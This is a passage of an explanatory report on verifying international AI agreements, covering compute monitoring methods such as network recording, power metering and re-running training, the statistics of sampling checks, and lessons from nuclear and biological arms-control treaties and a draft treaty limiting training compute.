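Here N is the number of possible hashes. With 64-bit hashes, the first match would come after about 5.4 billion packets, or nine seconds at the highest packet rate. With 128-bit hashes, it would take about 1,200 years, so Amodo treats 128 bits as the minimum.

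Storage and space are less of an obstacle, but they add to the cost. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when a chatbot sends its answer word by word, each token is sent with about 200 bytes of packaging. An operator whose models produced a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes of this packaging daily. Amodo notes that its approach would need a server on every link, and that data centres are already introducing links four times as fast as the one it tested.

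### Sensors from outside the chip industry

A power meter on a supply cable doesn't depend on the chip maker. The operator declares what the chips were doing, engineers calculate how much power that work should have used, and the verifying side compares this estimate with the meter reading.

Suppose a hall has 10,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt at full load. The declared work should need 7 megawatts, but the meter shows 8. The extra megawatt could run about 1,000 chips. But if the calculation is only accurate to within 10 per cent, error could account for up to 700 of them. Baker and colleagues list better calculations of this kind as an open research problem, along with tests to detect code and data designed to mislead the checkers.

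Power use may also show what type of work the chips are doing. MIRI's summary suggests that inspectors could first watch some known workloads at a data centre to learn what harmless use looks like there. The 1988 nuclear experiment served a similar purpose. The sensors could also check how much data moves between groups of chips, because large training runs need fast connections. An agreement could limit the speed of those connections to make large runs harder without anyone looking at the data.

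The readings are much less precise than a record of the computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this imprecision as an advantage when both sides worry about secrets. It also describes outside measurements as harder to manipulate, in some ways, than reports from chips that a hostile state controls. The checking side has to trust its own meter and the wiring. The operator has to trust that the meter records no more than agreed, which is easier to establish for a simple instrument. At the workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early research on whether power readings can identify broad types of workload without revealing secrets.

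### Re-running part of the work

Traffic records and power readings can show that something does not fit the operator's account. Re-running tests the account itself. For a training run, it would go like this:

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the checking side their hashes.
2. The operator also keeps the code and the data used in each interval.
3. After the hashes are fixed, the checking side chooses some intervals at random.
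4. A computer in a sealed room loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
5. The checking side learns whether they match.

A match is good evidence that the operator described that part of the run correctly, including the data and the amount of compute. It would also help confirm the number of training tokens, which published weights do not reveal.

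Shorter intervals reduce the compute needed for each check. If the operator divides a run into 1,000 intervals, re-running 300 of them takes 30 per cent as much compute as the original run. With 100,000 intervals, 300 checks take only 0.3 per cent. But saving the weights 100,000 times for a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take 320,000 terabytes of storage, unless the operator could recreate some versions when needed instead of storing them all.

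A re-run may also give a slightly different answer even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In models made of many "expert" sub-networks, a tiny difference may send a token to another expert and change the output. Engineers can make the chips add in a fixed order, which Cankaya reports has produced identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip. They can instead accept small differences, but this gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat, so the checking side has to know how large the differences are when the operator is honest.

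Inference, the use of a finished model, is easier to check than training. One server or a small group of servers can repeat a question and answer, while a single step in a large training run may involve thousands of chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists checks on training as a direction for future research, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on training compute rely on self-reporting because there is no technical method to verify that compute.

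Some researchers therefore want to begin with inference. A government could declare a data centre inference-only, and checks would confirm that it only ran approved models. This would help to verify the promise to announce every large training run, because an unannounced run there would be a breach whatever its size or purpose. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that these checks could support a pause on training but warns against relying on them alone. Checks on training are harder to build, but they would allow some training to continue under agreed limits. A government with only inference checks might choose a complete ban on training because it could not verify anything milder.

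Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. The operator would produce a mathematical proof that a computation gave the stated result, and the verifier could check it without seeing the model or the data. Producing these proofs has been many orders of magnitude slower than running the computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and that proofs that keep pace with leading models are becoming plausible for inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that recent studies still judged them impractical for training at the largest scale.

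### How many checks are enough

Checkers do not need to examine everything. If a fraction *f* of the chips did undeclared work, a randomly chosen chip is innocent with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* randomly chosen chips are all innocent with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of chips doing undeclared work | Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one |
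|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, provided that the total is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But 1 per cent of a larger stock is more chips. In a stock of 100,000 chips comparable to the H100, it is 1,000 chips, which could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ useful operations in 100 days, over a third of the estimated compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret run they could tolerate and calculate the number of checks from that.

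At ten checks a day, inspectors would need 30 days to reach 95 per cent, which might be soon enough for a 100-day run but not for a shorter one. The sample should cover different times as well as different chips. If every chip did undeclared work on one day in a hundred, a single visit would probably find nothing, however many chips the inspectors examined.

The formula is correct only if a check always recognises undeclared work. If a check recognises it only half the time, the chance of finding a 1 per cent breach with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent. False alarms are just as much of a problem. If a technical fault causes one in a thousand checks on an honest operator to fail, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks is 26 per cent.

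Cankaya worries that the checking side cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from a fault or from cheating. The arrangement will soon collapse if the checking side treats every fault as cheating, but the checks will deter nobody if the operator can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya wants extensive testing beforehand to learn which faults are common. He also wants an agreed series of steps in which the operator reveals more and more until both sides can tell a malfunction from a deception, though the working paper does not specify what those steps would be.

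A clean sample provides no evidence about chips outside the declared stock, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave hidden compute out of their design. The proponents of Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, are fairly unconcerned about hidden compute. Rodriguez and Cox report the proponents' estimate that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. But the estimate is for a world in which few owners have had a reason to hide their chips from such checks.

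### What a check gives away

To limit what a rival could learn from the checks, the sealed room in Cankaya's system releases very little, by default only the hashes that passed. The two sides' computers must agree before anything leaves, and the operator's equipment passes the message on, so that the checking side cannot hide extra information in it.

A dishonest checking side could still make its computer fail on purpose, and each failure would send one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cankaya therefore wants a limit on how many faults either side will tolerate before an investigation. At a thousand such signals a day, copying the weights of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro would take about 70 million years, but one bit might be enough to reveal whether a laboratory had started using a certain technique.

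The number of bits in a report sets an upper limit on what the report can disclose, but information could also leave through radio signals, sounds and the people who maintain the equipment. Those risks would be much harder to quantify, and a government that fears espionage may care about them more than about the official reports. Cankaya proposes sensors for unusual signals and mixed teams of inspectors who watch one another.

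### The first working systems

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) profiles a small group of engineers developing verification technology for data centres. Much of this work is still limited to single racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network recording with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It compares the results using DiFR, a method designed to tolerate small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and on memory wipes, which clear a chip's memory so that no hidden program can remain.

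The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the inventors, who may not think of the attacks that a hostile state would try. But the conditions still differ greatly from those in a data centre with 100,000 chips, whose owner has months to prepare and strong reasons to cheat.

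The equipment need not be very expensive. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their recorder in a few months. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a complete system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. No one has yet equipped a large data centre with such a system, so these figures are targets or guesses.

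### The July letter and the proposed consortium

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of developing their successors, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone.

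In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not call for one now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The request is addressed to the government and does not commit any company to letting a competitor's equipment into its data centres. But it shows that many people who would have to work under such checks want somebody to develop them.

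The Institute for Progress responded in August with a more detailed plan for an AI Verification Consortium, in which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would work with AI companies, chip designers and philanthropists. By the think tank's count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of verification, and no organisation was responsible for having the tools ready in time. Philanthropists could start the consortium alone, but the institute thinks government involvement would help bring competing companies together and show engineers what future agreements might need.

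The consortium would first give engineers access to hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. The institute also recommends prizes for well-defined problems, such as using power readings to identify a type of work.

A larger competition would imitate an agreement between rivals. Each team would get a small cluster, use it for real AI work and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how the cluster may be used. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This would produce a record the field badly needs of how often the checks fail against people trying to beat them. The record would be incomplete, because a state might save its best methods for a real agreement.

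The last step would be a fully verifiable pilot data centre. It would combine the separate tools in one building, run advanced models at an acceptable cost, and let intelligence agencies look for ways to deceive the system. The institute expects this to take several pilots. It intends the data centre for inference, so even a successful pilot would leave the harder problem of verifying training unsolved.

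China has no seat in the consortium as described. The institute recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, but Beijing may not accept equipment that American companies and intelligence agencies have developed and tested without Chinese involvement. Cankaya's approach would be easier to accept because each side would bring its own computers and both would need to trust only the glass, the cables and the guards. Chinese engineers would still want to test the whole system themselves.

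In December 2026 none of these systems was ready for an agreement between rival states. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Technical checks could later allow the data centres to reopen.

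## What a formal treaty regime adds

Almost every check described so far needs the consent of the state or company being checked, which can later withdraw it. A treaty can turn that consent into a legal obligation that lasts for years, with agreed penalties for a state that breaks it. How much this helps depends on the treaty's terms. One arms treaty gave foreign inspectors a permanent post outside a missile factory, while another has no inspectors.

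### The parts of a regime

| Part | What it does | Closest informal substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined obligation | Fixes what counts as a breach | Identical public pledges with agreed definitions | Legal force |
| Compulsory declarations | Give inspectors a list to check | Voluntary lists, or reports under domestic law | A duty to the rival to list everything |
| Routine inspections | Check the declared sites | Visits and devices that the owner accepts by contract | Lasting access |
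| Challenge inspections | Let a state demand access to an undeclared site | Satellite images and tips | A way into the building |
| Standing body | Collects reports, sends inspectors and updates the rules | A network of national AI institutes | Authority over its members |
| Dispute procedure | Sets deadlines for answers | Official talks and an incident channel | A duty to answer |
| Agreed consequences | Tell a cheat what to expect | One side's own sanctions or export controls | Prior agreement on what triggers them |

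Rivals can adopt some features of a treaty regime without signing a treaty. The United States and China could agree on what counts as a training run and promise to answer each other's questions within five days. They could also exchange lists of data centres and admit each other's inspectors for as long as both wanted to. Challenge inspections are much harder to copy, because a government hiding a data centre will not voluntarily admit inspectors to it.

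A binding rule also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose both sides have promised to admit inspectors within a day. An honest state might still refuse 5 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect a military secret, while a cheating state might refuse 60 per cent of the time. A refusal would then multiply the odds that a state is cheating by 12, raising an estimated probability of 20 per cent to 75 per cent.

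### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the figures. The two sides declared 31 facilities in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, and inspectors had 90 days to check the data at all of them. By May 1991 the Americans had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviets 1,846. Each side could also make short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections of all types, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

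The hardest case was a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much the same, and so did their canisters and railway wagons. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution. In July 1988, 24 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors to a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plants. At Votkinsk the check worked like this:

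1. Any wagon big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile stopped at the gate.
2. The inspectors weighed and measured it.
3. An imaging device showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres.
4. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

The eight openings were a useful deterrent even without the imaging device. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and 8 of them were banned ones in the wrong canisters, eight random openings would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one. The Soviet Union also kept the inside of its factory secret. The network recorders that engineers propose for data centres follow the same principle of checking what leaves the building. But checking is harder for a model's weights, which can leave through any cable,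 than for a missile, which needs a railway wagon.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors could visit only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and intelligence to find hidden missiles elsewhere. This was easier because the treaty banned the whole class of missiles, as well as flight tests. Once the two sides had destroyed their declared stocks, any such missile seen anywhere was a breach. A limit on the size of training runs would lack this advantage, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

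The INF Treaty had a standing commission, which met 26 times and adopted 16 amendments to the detailed inspection rules. The treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspections ended in May 2001. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The inspectors at Votkinsk might not have helped even if they had still been there, because the dispute was about a cruise missile and the plant made ballistic ones.

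### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted IAEA inspectors while it ran the secret weapons programme that came to light in 1991. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. Inspectors normally had access only to agreed points within declared sites. They were good at checking that declared material stayed in place, but had little information about anything else in the country.

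Some of the gaps were legal. A government did not have to send the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build most of the plant in secret without breaking its agreement. The agency could request a special inspection at other sites, but states came to see this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some states thought the agency should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material.

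After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the International Atomic Energy Agency changed its rule on plant designs in 1992, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement for states to adopt. The protocol gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, and to other places when they have a question or find an inconsistency. States that adopt it must also report on a much wider range of nuclear activities. Inspectors can take environmental samples outside declared facilities to look for traces of nuclear work.

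By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols, which give the agency wider access. Even with that access, the agency can take a long time to conclude that a state is hiding nothing. According to an EU statement to the agency's board, the IAEA had drawn its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements.

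Two of nuclear inspectors' most useful tools have no good equivalent for AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical traces, so an inspector in a data centre cannot take a sample that shows what the chips did last month. Nuclear inspectors can also base the frequency of their visits on a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a new capability will appear.

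The precedent is also weaker for the United States and China because both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty requires full safeguards only from its other members. The United States accepted all the measures in the protocol, while China accepted only those relevant to its links with states that have no nuclear weapons.

Recent events in Iran show that a legal right of access doesn't guarantee entry. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had not let inspectors see it by November 2026 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It had also kept them out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In February Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). In November four Western governments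 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

A refusal is harder to interpret after a bombing than in peacetime, because even an honest state might fear that inspectors' findings would help the next attack. But the treaty did put the lack of evidence on the official record. The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna noted that the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian sites, including the highly enriched uranium. No comparable body would publicly record such a gap if China or the United States stopped answering questions about AI.

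### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, clearly bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not require them to declare their laboratories and has no inspectorate to visit them. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large biological weapons programme in violation of it. When anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the other members had no right to inspect the site, and the visits to Russian sites in the 1990s took place under a separate statement by three governments. Members have agreed to exchange information each year, but the exchange is not legally binding, and for most of the convention's history fewer than half took part. Talks on an inspection protocol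 began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

The convention was legally binding, but that did nothing to verify compliance. Outsiders had better grounds for trusting the American naval pledges of 1991, which had no legal force, than for trusting the Soviet signature on the convention. If a treaty obliged the United States and China to announce their training runs but included no checks, each would learn about as much as it would from the other's press releases.

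### Which AI agreements could states check?

In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed how far states could verify different kinds of AI agreements with existing tools, and how far they could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
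| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could already verify agreements to give each other something or to build something together. These agreements are politically limited because the sender has to accept some risk that the receiver will misuse the chips or knowledge. States could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, such as a promise to announce every large training run.

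Harack and colleagues describe two ways to change that. Both need a neutral data centre, which the two sides would build and guard together. It would do the job of the sealed computer room, using agreed software to check an operator's data against earlier hashes. In one version, the hashes come from confidential computing, a security feature of some existing chips that protects data during use. In the other, they come from recorders on the network. Harack and colleagues think such recorders might take only several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take years to design and install.

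The study makes pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that secret military work will need checks too. But its favourable forecast depends on an effort that governments had barely begun by December 2026. Harack added in April 2026 that existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but was not designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China. So the version that states could introduce soonest is also the easiest for a rival to defeat. Neither version finds undeclared chips. To find those, Harack and colleagues rely largely on satellites and intelligence.

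Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose enforcing the rules in hardware. A secure processor beside each chip would block any computation that broke an agreed limit, and authorised parties could update the rules together. This would prevent a breach instead of revealing it too late. But, as with attestation, each side would have to trust whoever made the chips.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

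In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so. It contains every part of a formal regime, and its main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run.

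| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report the code, data and size beforehand, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. The estimated training compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost ten times the maximum for a new model. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much compute. The commentary on the draft is less strict than its text and describes the middle band as requiring developers to report their runs but not to get approval.

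Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their lists at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously, and any chips they could not monitor well enough would have to stay switched off. If one country questioned another's conduct, the second country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. Penalties would range from extra monitoring and sanctions to sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

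The draft also provides for challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, must first approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The veto greatly weakens the part of a treaty that is hardest to copy informally. Scher and colleagues think both countries would insist on control over the agreement, and they expect each to continue its own intelligence work.

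The low limit on training also makes small breaches hard to find. By the draft's optimistic estimate of chip speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Eight such groups, with 128 chips costing about $4 million in total, could do it in about three months if the connections between them did not slow the work. That is far too few chips for satellites to detect. The reply is that the limit includes a safety margin. A run a hundred times larger would need about 12,000 chips for 100 days, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of that size.

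They accept that neither government wants such a treaty at present, and propose reaching it in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What no treaty can establish

Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell what had left the plant, but not what the Soviet government would do once the inspections ended. An AI treaty would have the same problem, because a country could obey every rule while building up chips and staff for the day it withdrew. The draft allows for limits on chip production to make this harder, but inspectors would still be judging the country's capabilities, not its intentions.

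Ideas are even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because otherwise developers could make better models without using more compute. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of about 7. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The top companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so it may be feasible to monitor many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on an entirely different approach to AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

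A treaty also has to allow for members that leave. The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Under the MIRI draft, a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large groups of chips or disable them under supervision. This could work if the country cooperated, but one that wanted to restart training would have little reason to. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not stop its programme. A departing country would also keep its researchers' knowledge and any hidden copies of its models.

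### Months or years of negotiation

Diplomats can work quickly once leaders want an agreement. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) records that the United States presented a draft with a full set of verification measures on 4 March 1987. By July the Soviet Union had accepted data exchange and on-site inspection in principle, and the leaders signed in December. But the two countries had begun talks on these missiles in 1981. The treaty on long-range weapons took nine years. Reforming nuclear safeguards took six, from the discoveries in Iraq to the 1997 protocol, which states then had to adopt one by one.

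AI changes a great deal even in the nine months that the INF Treaty took to go from first draft to signature. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the compute of the largest data centre would grow by a factor of 2.4 in that time, and more than a thousandfold over six years if the trend lasted that long. Companies also release models faster than diplomats usually agree on a text. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3.

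Better training methods would also weaken a treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Developers could then train it without telling anyone, because the run would fall below the draft's reporting threshold. If AI systems take over much of the research, as the July letter's signatories expected, this could happen sooner.

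A treaty can set the principles and let a standing body change the numerical thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the body's director-general could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Lower thresholds would bring more training runs and smaller sites under the rules, and inspectors would need time to find and equip those sites.

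Harack and colleagues say new methods of checking missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible. The United States and China could likewise define a training run, exchange lists of large data centres and test monitoring equipment before formal negotiations begin. Their diplomats would then have more time to discuss who may enter undeclared buildings.

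## Why inspection is hard for rivals to accept

Governments seldom let a rival's inspectors in, even when a limit on weapons would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse mainly because of what inspectors would see besides any cheating. The usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete in their view, because inspectors with enough access would catch the cheating.

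### Enough access, but not too much

The argument has five steps:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain from a deal to limit them.
2. A deal lasts only if each side would probably catch the other cheating.
3. A state can always make its own cheating easier to catch by showing the other side more.
4. The same access exposes weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race.
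5. If every level of access that would reveal cheating also exposes too much, the two sides make no deal.

There is one exception. If satellites and spies can already detect cheating well enough, a state does not have to open anything.

Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model in which one state may secretly arm and the other watches. Leaving aside a discount for future gains, the first state stays honest if:

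chance that cheating comes to light × reward lost ≥ expected gain from cheating

Suppose a secret project costs 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 60. The expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If a state that breaks the deal loses a reward worth 10, cheating must be discovered at least half the time to deter it. In the model, a successful project is always discovered, because the newly armed state uses its weapon to bargain. That accounts for 10 per cent of cases, so the minimum level of transparency is the level at which monitoring catches about 44 per cent of the rest.

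Inspection must also not reveal too much, because the watching state must gain more from keeping the deal than from exploiting what it has seen. Suppose it would break the deal for any gain above 10 units. The figures below are invented to show how the two limits interact.

| Access | Breaches caught | Watcher's possible gain, few secrets nearby | Watcher's possible gain, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
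| Satellites only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Meters at the fence | 30% | 1 | 5 |
| Scheduled visits | 50% | 3 | 15 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 90% | 8 | 40 |

Either meters or scheduled visits would support a deal at a site with few secrets. At a site with many, meters protect the secrets but detect too little, and scheduled visits detect enough but reveal too much. A deal can therefore fail even if neither state plans to cheat.

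If access revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could keep granting access until the other was satisfied. Negotiators who want a deal should therefore work at least as hard on protecting secrets as on catching breaches.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and on the conflict over Iraq's weapons after 1990.

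Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. It obstructed them mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was then trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior officials in Washington took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, but a government with no hidden weapons might also have refused if it feared a coup.

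Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

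The third case is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The second round of talks succeeded after the United States proposed the narrower check later used at Votkinsk, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

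The Iraqi recordings are the best evidence here because the officials were talking among themselves. The missile talks are harder to interpret because leaders who want a deal for other reasons are also inclined to call its risks small.

### Where data centres fall

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two variables. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

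| | Few uses elsewhere | Many uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: close inspections of a narrow field | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". In the late 1970s, for example, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban weapons against satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

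The two studies share an author but differ on why talks on freezing long-range missiles failed in 1964 and similar talks succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because both countries had moved them into silos while space rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, but one pair of talks is too little evidence to tell which mattered more.

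A large data centre is easy to spot, but its military use is hard to recognise, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model that picks bombing targets. Data centres also score high on integration. One cluster may serve scientists, businesses, spies and soldiers, as Daley notes. An inspector who came to measure a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley places data centres between missiles and biotechnology, while Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and put AI in the dead zone.

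Their verdict, however, concerns limits on military AI. A promise to announce every large training run would cover military and civilian runs alike, so inspectors would only have to measure a run's size, not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. Announcing all large runs would cost the economy very little, though banning them could be expensive.

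This solves only the problem of recognition. The building still contains secrets, and if a government moved its secret work elsewhere, its rival would worry about the sites that remained closed to inspectors.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's 2026 article argues that in AI these difficulties feed each other:

1. A government fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it provides less.
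2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal in the rival's capital use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid.

Advances in AI speed up the extraction of secrets from inspection data, because software that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find secrets there. AI can also help a cheating state hide its violations. Daley concludes that better monitoring may therefore leave less room for agreement.

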